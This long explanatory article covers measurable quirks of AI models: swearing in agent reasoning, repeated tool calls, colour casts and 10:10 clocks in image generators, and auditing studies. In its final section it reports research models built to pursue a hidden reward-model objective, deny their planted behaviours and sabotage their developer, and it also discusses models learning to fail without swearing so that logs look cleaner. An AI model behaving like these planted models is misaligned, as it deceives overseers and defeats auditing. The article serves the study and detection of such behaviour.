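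The search used a word list that covered "fuck" and its variants, along with milder terms such as "shit", "goddamn" and "wtf", and checked only the model's reasoning and messages. It excluded tool calls and their results, since a program's code or a web page may contain a swear word that doesn't reflect the model's habits. It also excluded the programming language Brainfuck, a gene called FucK and the WTF-8 text encoding.

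Censored forms didn't count either. In one run, Inkling 2 Small wrote "F*CK" 787 times and the full word five times. Those five uses were enough for the run to count, but a model that always used the asterisk would appear never to swear.

Fourteen models used at least one word on the list, and six of them wrote "fuck".

| Model | Share of runs with any swear word | Runs with "fuck" |
|---|---|---|
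| MiMo V2.6 Pro (Xiaomi) | 8.2% | 27 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 4.8% | 50 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash (Xiaomi) | 4.5% | 1 |
| Ember-1 (Fireworks) | 1.8% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4% | 1 |

MiMo V2.6 Pro comes first mainly because of "wtf", which it wrote 1,944 times. It wrote "fuck" in only 0.8% of its runs, less than half the share for Inkling 2 Small. Counting words instead of runs would change the comparison, since 241 of Inkling 2 Small's 316 uses of "fuck" came from two runs in which it got caught in a loop.

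How often MiMo V2.6 Pro swore also depended on the task. Half of its runs with swearing came from ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. The model swore in 133 of 198 runs there (67%), compared with about 4% of runs on all the other benchmarks combined. A developer who tested it only on short questions might never have seen it swear.

None of the 14 models is from OpenAI or Anthropic. That may be only because these companies withhold more of their models' reasoning, and the search can't cover withheld text.

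### A habit of newer models

Every model that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. The 44 older models didn't swear once in 60,949 runs, though 23 of them supplied too little reasoning text for Vals AI to draw conclusions. The newer models also wrote far more, which gave them more chances to swear.

Comparing two versions of one model on the same benchmark removes some of this difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs, while MiMo V2.5 Pro, released in April, swore in none of 198. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

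The pattern has at least one exception outside the study. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude swore at a broken coding challenge and said it had done everything it could. Older models evidently could swear, even if too rarely for the search to catch.

Connor Frank, who wrote both Vals reports, doesn't fully understand the cause, but he suspects it is the harder tasks that developers now train models on. A model that often reaches dead ends in training may fall back on the language it learned in pretraining from frustrated people in similar situations.

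Xiaomi's work between its two versions fits this idea. According to IT之家's *小米直播训练MiMo-V2.6模型，罗福莉称沉寂半年钻研一件事* (2026), the company spent nearly half a year finding out how far it could scale up reinforcement learning. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about two billion tokens, or roughly 80,000 per rollout. The rewards came from test cases and scoring guides. If these check only the work, a model can swear throughout a rollout without lowering its reward.

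But 44 of the 58 newer models never swore, and many of their developers presumably train on hard tasks too. Xiaomi could test the theory by giving the same tasks to copies of MiMo V2.6 saved at different points in its training. If the swearing appeared during reinforcement learning and grew as the training tasks got harder, the theory would look much stronger.

Training can change how often a model swears. Fireworks made Ember-1 by training Kimi K3 to perform as well with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Ember-1's share of runs with swearing was nearly four times Kimi K3's, even though it wrote less text. The two models may not have had the same mix of tasks, so the true difference could be smaller.

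### Does swearing predict failure?

Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 50 runs. Of the 48 that were graded, 46 failed. Vals AI still concluded that the swearing "doesn't predict failure", because about 75% of all graded runs failed and 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing.

That conclusion is too strong. The figures show that swearing is a poor way to find most failures, but it is still informative when it occurs. Bayes' rule separates the two:

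$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{swear})}{P(\text{succeed}\mid\text{swear})}=\frac{P(\text{swear}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{swear}\mid\text{succeed})}\times\frac{P(\text{fail})}{P(\text{succeed})}$$

Overall, about three runs failed for every one that succeeded. Among runs whose reasoning contained the word, 46 failed and 2 succeeded, a ratio of 23 to 1. A failing run was therefore nearly eight times as likely to contain the word as a successful one. This estimate is rough because only two successful runs contained the word.

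The other models show a similar pattern. Of the 33 graded runs in which one of them wrote "fuck", 29 failed. TechSpot reports a success rate of 12% for runs with swearing, compared with 39% for all runs. The 12% figure may come from the same 33 runs, since four successes in 33 is also 12%.

Neither comparison shows that swearing helps predict failure once a developer knows how long a run has lasted. Inkling 2 Small never wrote "fuck" in a run of under 100 steps, and 48 of the 50 runs had at least 200. Long runs tend to involve hard tasks, which fail more often whether or not the model swears. A better test would compare runs with and without swearing on the same task, after the same number of steps.

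An alarm is also more useful if it comes early. For Inkling 2 Small, 95 of the 112 steps with "fuck" came in the second half of a run. In one run, the model swore, wrote that nothing worked, and submitted its answer twelve steps later. An alarm would give more warning with MiMo V2.6 Pro, since 24 of its 35 such steps came in the first half. But on ProgramBench, an alarm triggered by any swear word would go off in two out of three runs, and some alarms would be false. Inkling 2 Small also swore when it concluded that it had finally understood a task.

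### Removing the word or the problem

Developers could penalise the swearing in training, but a model can avoid the penalty without getting any better at the task.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. Suppose 16 rollouts attempt a task, success earns 1 point, failure earns 0, and any rollout that swears loses 0.1. If the task is so hard that all 16 fail, and four of them swear, the average reward is −0.025. The four that swore are 0.075 below the average. The other twelve are 0.025 above it, so training makes them more likely even though they also failed.

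Because of the penalty, the model learns to fail without swearing. It would otherwise have learned nothing from this task, since all 16 would have scored the same. This happens most on the hardest tasks, where the swearing was a clue.

Swearing is a weak clue that a run has failed, so losing it would not be a disaster. It appeared in only 4% of Inkling 2 Small's failed runs. The greater danger is that the developer mistakes cleaner reasoning for progress. If the model replaces "WTF" with a calm "Let me check again" and then makes the same mistake, someone skimming the log is less likely to notice the problem.

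If the only objection to the swearing is that users might read it, an output-level control is the better choice. Software can mask the swear words on the user's screen and leave the original reasoning in the developer's logs. Such a control doesn't change the model's underlying tendency, which made it second best in most of the other cases but is an advantage here.

If the objection is that the agent gets stuck, the developer needs to reward what a stuck agent should do, such as trying another approach or reporting that it has failed. Swearing might then become rarer without being trained against directly. The developer could check this by measuring success rates and wasted steps along with swearing. Improvement in all three would suggest that the agent handles problems better, but if only the swearing declined, training had probably changed just the agent's language.

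Swearing could even be a useful signal for restarting an agent. To test this, each time an agent swore, software could randomly either let it continue or restart it from an earlier step with a fresh context. If the restarted runs succeeded more often, the developer would have a reason to leave the swearing in.

### Repeated tool calls in MiMo-V2.6-Pro

The longest outburst in the Vals data came from a different fault, a repetition loop that deleting the swear words would not have fixed. While trying to find an asteroid's orbit, Inkling 2 Small wrote a reply of more than 500,000 characters that repeated the same few sentences. It then looped for another 37 steps, until it had filled its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once.

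Agents can also repeat themselves in tool calls, which Xiaomi treated as a defect to fix at once in MiMo-V2.6-Pro. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that Xiaomi released the model on 22 September 2026 and published its weights. The model immediately ranked first among open-weight models on a widely used index, according to Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). On 25 September, Xiaomi replaced it, under the same name, with a version meant to repeat tool calls less often.

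Xiaomi counted a tool call as a repeat if the same response already contained a call to the same tool with the same normalised arguments. Arguments are the details of a call, such as the name of the file to open. Normalising puts them into a standard form so that, for example, an extra space doesn't make two equivalent calls look different.

One way to turn this into a rate is to count the calls $n_r$ in each response $r$ and the number $u_r$ that are distinct:

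$$\text{repeat rate}=\frac{\sum_r (n_r-u_r)}{\sum_r n_r}$$

A response that opens the same file three times and runs one test makes four calls, two of them distinct, so half of its calls are repeats.

### Why Xiaomi could act within days

The definition requires no judgement, so a short program can apply it to every response in a log or a training run, without a human rater or a second model. By contrast, two experienced reviewers mostly disagreed about which uses of "rather than" were annoying.

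An agent that opens the same file three times in a single response gets no new information from the second and third calls, and the user pays for the extra tokens and waits longer. If the tool sends an email or places an order, repeating the call may do real damage. A few tasks require identical calls, such as drawing several random samples, but they are rare enough that a developer loses little by discouraging all repeats.

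Removing these repeated calls doesn't hide a useful sign, though removing the swearing might. A model that makes several calls in one response usually writes them all before it sees any result, so the second call usually can't be a reaction to the failure of the first.

Xiaomi could also have got the examples it needed from its own training. Five days before the release, the model was still undergoing reinforcement learning with a mixture of tools and tasks. If each of the 25,088 rollouts in a training step contained 20 responses, and 1% of responses had a repeated tool call, one step would supply about 5,000 examples, each of which a program could mark automatically. The 20 and the 1% are invented for illustration.

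A developer who can't retrain a model can easily set the software that runs its tools to skip exact duplicate calls and return the first result again. The model still uses tokens to write the duplicate call, but an email, for example, goes out only once.

### What the count leaves out

The measure misses near-identical calls because it requires an exact match. Searching for "Paris weather" and then "weather in Paris" counts as two distinct calls, as does reading lines 1 to 100 of a file and then lines 1 to 101. If training penalises only exact repeats, a model could learn to vary its calls slightly, much as story-writing models switched to new names when researchers banned the old ones.

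The count also misses repeats across steps. An agent that makes one call per response and runs the same failing command at each of 37 steps has a repeat rate of zero. Repeating a call across steps is probably worse for the user than a duplicate within one response, and it is a better sign that the agent is stuck.

Extending the definition across steps would make it much less exact. An agent that edits a file should run the same test again, as a programmer would. A fair measure would count the second call only if nothing relevant had changed since the first, which a program can't always determine. For example, an agent checking whether a website is back online has to repeat the same call to find out whether anything has changed.

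### One name for two versions

Xiaomi kept the same name, so its customers didn't have to change their software, but this makes the effect of the replacement harder to study. A test result labelled only "MiMo-V2.6-Pro" could come from either version. People who had downloaded the first weights would also continue to see the old behaviour until they downloaded the new ones.

An update may change more than its target. In February 2026, Xiaomi updated a smaller model, MiMo-V2-Flash, also without changing its name. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the new version used 30% fewer tokens, but its score fell from 94.8 to 91.1. On a programming test, it used 15% fewer tokens and its score rose from 83.2 to 84.9. A customer who noticed weaker mathematics that month could not have told from the name that the model had changed.

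Outsiders can see such changes when versions have distinct names. Vals AI lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a version labelled 1017 separately, and found swearing in 0.4% of runs with V4.1 Flash and 0.06% of runs with 1017. A shared name would have combined these results into one average.

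## Colour casts and fixed clock times in image generators

Some quirks of image generators are as easy to measure with a program as Xiaomi's duplicate tool calls. A digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, usually from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Equal amounts make grey or white, and too little blue makes the picture look yellow.

### The yellow tint in ChatGPT's images

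In March 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* announced that GPT-4o could now make pictures itself. Users began complaining within days that the pictures were yellow, according to Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow*. A post on 17 May asking why AI images were "getting more and more yellow" received 274,000 likes in ten days.

Freepik, which sells image tools, measured the tint in *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*. It told GPT-4o to copy a set of high-quality pictures exactly, then compared the average colours of the copies with those of the originals. The copies were slightly darker in red, green and blue, but blue fell much more than the other two. Freepik tried adding about 12 points to blue and 5 to red to offset the average losses. It doesn't say how many pictures it used.

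The copying test shows that the tint didn't depend on users asking for warm scenes. It may also explain why images seemed to be getting yellower. If each copy keeps 93% of the blue (an invented figure), a picture edited five times keeps about 70%, even though the model hasn't changed. Freepik didn't test repeated copying, but users of a later OpenAI model, Images 2.0, found visible noise building up across pictures within a chat. In *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, one user reported that OpenAI had fixed the build-up within days, but another still saw it.

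OpenAI has not published a cause for the tint. Users have suggested that GPT-4o learned it from photographs taken at sunset, or from old paintings and sepia prints. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why users complained mostly about ChatGPT, since other companies presumably train on similar pictures. Another theory is that the tint came from the many pictures people made with the new generator in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Those pictures couldn't have been in the training data of the model that made them, so they can't explain complaints from its first week.

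Another possible explanation is that human raters preferred golden light and preference training strengthened the tint, though there is no direct evidence. OpenAI could test this by showing raters the same picture with and without the tint.

It isn't clear whether later models removed the tint. OpenAI said pictures from Images 2.0 would feel less AI-generated, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised "more natural lighting" in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Neither statement mentions yellow or gives a measurement, but anyone with access to the new model could repeat Freepik's copying test.

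*CoDA* (2026), a paper on detecting AI images, concludes that colour distortion recurs across the main types of generator but takes a different form in each. In *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast*, a user of Google's image models described a pink tint that appeared after a change of version and was clear at high resolutions but barely visible at the lowest. A fault in the software that enlarges or processes the picture could produce this pattern, which would make it an ordinary bug rather than a quirk of the model.

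A tint can also distort other measurements. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of the skin tones that two image generators give people, points out that warm lighting changes the measured colour of skin. The researchers therefore used each picture's background to correct its colours before measuring skin tone.

### Correcting the finished picture

Freepik found that adding a fixed amount to each colour corrected some pictures too much and others too little. It got better results by multiplying:

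$$I'_c=\alpha_c\,I_c$$

Here $I_c$ is a pixel's value for colour $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is a single factor applied to that colour across the whole picture. Freepik tried a range of factors and kept those that brought the copies closest to the originals.

Suppose the model cuts blue by 15%, so that a bright pixel's blue value falls from 200 to 170 and a dark one's from 40 to 34. Adding the average loss of 18 to both gives 188 and 52, which leaves the bright pixel too yellow and makes the dark one too blue. Dividing the reduced values by 0.85 instead restores 200 and 40.

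The correction doesn't require access to the model or knowledge of the cause. It works because the tint affects the whole picture in roughly the same way. But the strength of the tint varies between pictures, so fixed factors will leave some too warm and others too cold.

Adjusting the correction to each picture can remove yellow that the user wanted. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* offers a script that measures how yellow a picture is and subtracts a corresponding amount from every pixel. The script can't distinguish an unwanted tint from a sunset that the user asked for, so it would make both less yellow.

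### Why clocks show ten past ten

Image generators also tend to draw clocks and watches at ten past ten. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) explains that advertisers have set watches to this time for decades, and that an experiment has linked the setting to a more positive response to the product. A model trained on advertising photographs could learn the position of the hands as part of what a watch looks like.

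Bayes' rule shows how hard such a default can be to override:

$$\frac{P(\text{2:35}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{10:10}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{2:35})}{P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{10:10})}\times\frac{P(\text{2:35})}{P(\text{10:10})}$$

Suppose 70% of the watches in the training pictures show 10:10 and 0.1% show 2:35. The words "showing 2:35" must then favour the right picture by 700 to 1 just to make the two times equally likely. If captions mostly describe the brand and the strap, the model has little opportunity to learn such a strong link. (The percentages are invented, and a generator doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.)

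Cazzaniga considers this origin plausible but did not test it. In a small experiment in Digital Camera World's *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?*, Adobe's Firefly generator showed 10:10 on watches more often than on other clocks, as one would expect if the pattern came from watch advertisements.

### Asking for another time

Cazzaniga had 52 models draw three identical clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models that were not given the requested times read the clocks, and a third model or Cazzaniga decided when their readings differed.

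| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | n/a | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| Same words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

The average was 34%, but the models differed widely. When the prompt gave the times in digits, three of the 20 models got every picture right and 11 got none right. Two of the three were versions of OpenAI's Images 2.5, which also set only 10 of 54 clocks to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. A developer can therefore largely remove the 10:10 default. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 however the prompt was worded.

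Describing the hands' positions in words, such as "the minute hand points exactly at the 7", worked no better than giving the time in digits. In an earlier trial, six pictures showed the requested time in print on the dial or in a date window, but the hands stayed at 10:10. Those models had evidently processed the digits but hadn't converted them into angles for the hands.

The drawing helped much more. MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine, though Flux.2 Pro got only four right. Two models couldn't accept a drawing, but among the 18 that could, the share of correct pictures was still 37 percentage points higher than with digits. Some models copied the drawing's plain, flat style, so part of the gain may come from having a simpler clock to draw.

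### Correcting or retraining

Adjusting the colours can't fix a clock that shows the wrong time. Someone has to erase the hands and redraw them at angles that depend on the requested time. Alternatively, software can generate several pictures and keep a correct one. Google's Nano Banana 2 drew the right time in six of nine pictures when the prompt gave it in digits. At that rate, three attempts would produce at least one correct picture 96% of the time, but more attempts don't help if a model always draws 10:10.

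Developers could also balance the training data, so that 10:10 is no more common than any other time. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tried this with an older open model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. They trained an adapter on 10,406 pictures of clocks that covered 712 of the 720 possible times, with 10:10 rarer than average. Fewer than 1% of the model's clocks had both hands within 6° of the requested position before this training, and the figure was still below 1% afterwards.

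They succeeded when they gave the model the angles directly. For a time of $h$ hours and $m$ minutes, the angles of the hour and minute hands are

$$\theta_h=2\pi\,\frac{(h \bmod 12)+m/60}{12},\qquad \theta_m=2\pi\,\frac{m}{60}$$

The researchers represented each angle $\theta$ by the pair $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$. A small network turned this pair into a token, which replaced the time in the prompt. The pair changes smoothly as a hand passes twelve, whereas the minute count jumps from 59 to 0. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks. With the plain angle instead of the pair, accuracy stayed below 1%.

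Training on pictures with a balanced mix of clock times can remove a model's bias toward 10:10 without teaching it what "2:35" looks like. Rebalancing may still be useful, because the researchers trained only a small adapter and left the part of the model that processes the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's latest models can evidently learn to draw the right time from text. The adapter also fixes only clocks. Models prompted for a quarter of a pizza often draw a whole one, and Güzelant and colleagues had to train a separate adapter for that.

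Fixing the yellow tint by rebalancing the training images would be even harder, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether those images caused it. If raters' preferences caused it, more varied photographs would not remove the cause.

### Pictures and descriptions in a loop

A default too weak to notice in one picture can become dominant when models work from each other's output. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a short text (*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, *Patterns*, 2025). A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. They repeated this for 100 rounds.

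The researchers ran 100 starting prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's choice of words. All 700 runs drifted towards a small set of generic scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. More randomness made each step larger but did not prevent the drift.

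Unlike the loop that OpenAI described for goblins, this one involved no training, so the models' weights stayed the same throughout. A slight imbalance is enough to produce such a result. Suppose a specific scene turns into a generic one with probability $a$ in each round, and a generic scene turns back with probability $b$. The share of generic scenes eventually settles at

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a=5\%$ and $b=0.5\%$ (invented figures), only one specific scene in 20 becomes generic in the first round, but about 91% of all scenes are generic after 100 rounds.

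The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, but that number is approximate. When they analysed each level of randomness separately, they found about 15 to 20 groups. Combining the results can't reduce the number of distinct scenes, so the 12 groups must be broader. The drift doesn't depend on this count, and it also occurred with other combinations of four generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model affected how far the content moved in each round much more than the choice of generator did.

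Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that Hintze attributes the scenes largely to "a bias in the dataset", meaning the kinds of things people photograph. The study did not vary the training data, so this is still a hypothesis. The instructions may have contributed too, because the researchers told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could turn an ordinary coast into a stormy one. The 50-word limit also forced LLaVA to leave out details that the generator then had to invent. Rerunning the loop with plain descriptions would be an easy way to check whether the lighthouses and palaces came from the instruction's wording.

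## Quirks planted on purpose to test whether auditors find them

OpenAI counted uses of the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher asked, and nobody knows how many other habits of deployed models have not been measured. Researchers therefore train known quirks into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what to look for, and measure how many of the quirks the auditors find.

In principle, the result also says something about quirks that nobody planted. If auditors find a share $r$ of the planted quirks, and the same audit turns up $F$ unplanned ones, the estimated total of unplanned quirks is

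$$\hat N=\frac{F}{r}$$

Suppose auditors find seven of ten planted quirks and 14 unplanned ones. The estimated total is then 20, which leaves six unfound. But this assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find. If auditors find unplanned quirks only half as often, the total is 40 and 26 remain. (The numbers are invented.)

### Anthropic's blind test

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to keep this objective secret. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained the model on made-up articles and memos that presented these biases as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five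 and new biases described in a prompt, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to the biases and list more than 90% of them. Two teams could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into features that each respond to a particular topic or pattern. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the training texts that activate it most.

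| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | A feature about reward model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | Odd answers, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data | Hints in answers, then word searches in the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Developer interface only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

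The first three teams succeeded by finding the made-up documents. Only one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main collection was one of these documents, so a random sample of 100 texts would have included one about 1% of the time. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined almost 200 of the most active features before finding the right one.

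Team 3 got the model to mention reward models and an "Oxford study" and planned to search the data for those terms. Before doing so, the team searched for Carlos Mendoza, a name the model had given to a fictional person, and found one of the documents. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to use the same few invented names, an unplanned quirk that helped the team find the planted one.

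Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their common cause. Without the data, the team couldn't rule out that someone had trained each behaviour into the model directly. The model could have supplied the missing information, since it would describe the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name, but the team didn't know to ask about it.

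Team 1's speed is weaker evidence for reading activations than it seems. Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search program, which compares the meanings of texts without using the audited model, and one of the made-up documents came 20th. Features did have an advantage when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with out-of-place chocolate, because a recipe like that doesn't resemble an article about reward models.

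There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so the hours they spent can't be used to rank the tools. The documents also stated the biases outright, whereas a slightly skewed reward signal leaves no written description of the bias it causes.

Reading the training data helps less when its effect is unexpected. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), people tried to predict what behaviour each of 64 datasets would produce in a small model. Their accuracy fell from 27 to 8 percentage points above chance as the effects became more surprising.

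### Automated auditors

A person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start over any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that Anthropic developed for this work.

One agent investigated the model from the 2025 study using chat, searches of the training data and tools for reading activations. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies of the agent in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

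That is a large gain, but perhaps smaller than it could have been. If runs were independent and the combining step never missed a correct answer, $n$ runs would succeed with probability

$$1-0.87^n$$

This gives 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If Anthropic combined more than four runs, it probably lost some correct findings, or the copies tended to miss the same quirks.

A different agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Such tests help a developer measure a quirk, but only after someone suspects it.

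The third agent holds hundreds of conversations, looking for anything strange, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then has to read the many conversations it flags. Anthropic also used the agent on Claude Opus 4, where it found an unplanned tendency that the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

Models that don't try to hide their behaviour are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to establish an error rate. An audit that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three 12.5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both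 25% of the time.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so that they could compare auditing tools on more than one model. Some of the behaviours resemble familiar chatbot habits, such as constant flattery or enthusiasm that grows during a conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

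Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the first group then admitted the behaviour in about 9% of answers, and the second group in about 51%. The researchers next trained every model not to admit it, using either a milder or a stronger method. After the stronger method, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

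An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
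| Continuing an answer someone else began, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model write something other than its usual replies. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the agent rarely discovered it by chatting with the model. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

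These tools helped only when a second model wrote a large, varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it didn't try continuing plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

Auditors also sometimes saw evidence of a quirk but failed to identify it. The separate audit's summaries plainly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Similarly, OpenAI's testers felt that something was off with GPT-4o but didn't identify what it was.

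Training made at least as much difference as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent do worse. Even with the tool for continuing plain text, the agent succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two groups trained on documents but averaged about 31% on the other two, for an overall rate of 58.0%.

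A successful run could also include nine wrong guesses, and a developer would have to check all ten. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may have correctly described quirks that Llama already had, which the researchers didn't remove.

### Reading the output or the activations

In AuditBench, tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best text-based tools. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

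Text-based auditing works only if the model writes something revealing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested this on models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical questions. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often an auditor discovered it by talking to the model, with a correlation of 0.79.

A newer technique translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

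$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The researchers' systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent using these autoencoders, without seeing the training data, found the 2025 model's hidden objective in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Activations can therefore reveal what the model's answers and the other tools usually did not, although the agent still failed in most runs.

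The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes refer to phrases that were never in the text. Training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activation, without checking each statement in it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the correct description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it won only 56–64% of the time against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four false claims added, when guessing would give 50%.

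In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved the results on auditing tasks. They also found that training the system for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

A developer who monitors only a model's output is most like an auditor who can only chat with the model. Such an auditor failed in the 2025 test and succeeded in about a third of the AuditBench runs. Unlike the auditor, a developer monitoring live traffic can't choose the questions, but sees far more answers, and real users may supply the unusual context that triggers a quirk. The developer would soon see constant flattery. If Anthropic's staff used the model, the developer would also see special praise for them, but would probably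 not recognise the pattern without comparing the answers staff received with those other people received.

### Getting a model to describe its own quirk

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Attaching the adapter to another model makes that model describe its own behaviours. An agent using the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours in AuditBench, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

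They also attached the adapter to a copy of the 2025 model rebuilt on Llama. The copy then reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from two, but never reported their cause, which was that it was trying to please reward models. The adapter also often makes models report behaviours they don't have.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained ordinary Llama models to imitate how secretive AuditBench models answered everyday requests, then questioned the copies. When asked directly, the copies admitted the planted behaviour in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the originals. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour could name at least its topic 78% of the time from three of the copies' answers, compared with 38% from the originals' answers.

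The 65% figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the version of each copy, from any point in its training, that admitted the quirk most often. But copying alone didn't produce the admissions. When Prasanna and colleagues copied a model without a planted quirk, the rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours, and 16.5% for the other two. The gains were much smaller for original models with the stronger secrecy training.

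### Are planted quirks easier or harder to find?

There is good evidence that the usual way of planting a quirk makes it too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same quirks in small models by different methods. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, so a stronger habit can't explain why some versions were easier to find than others.

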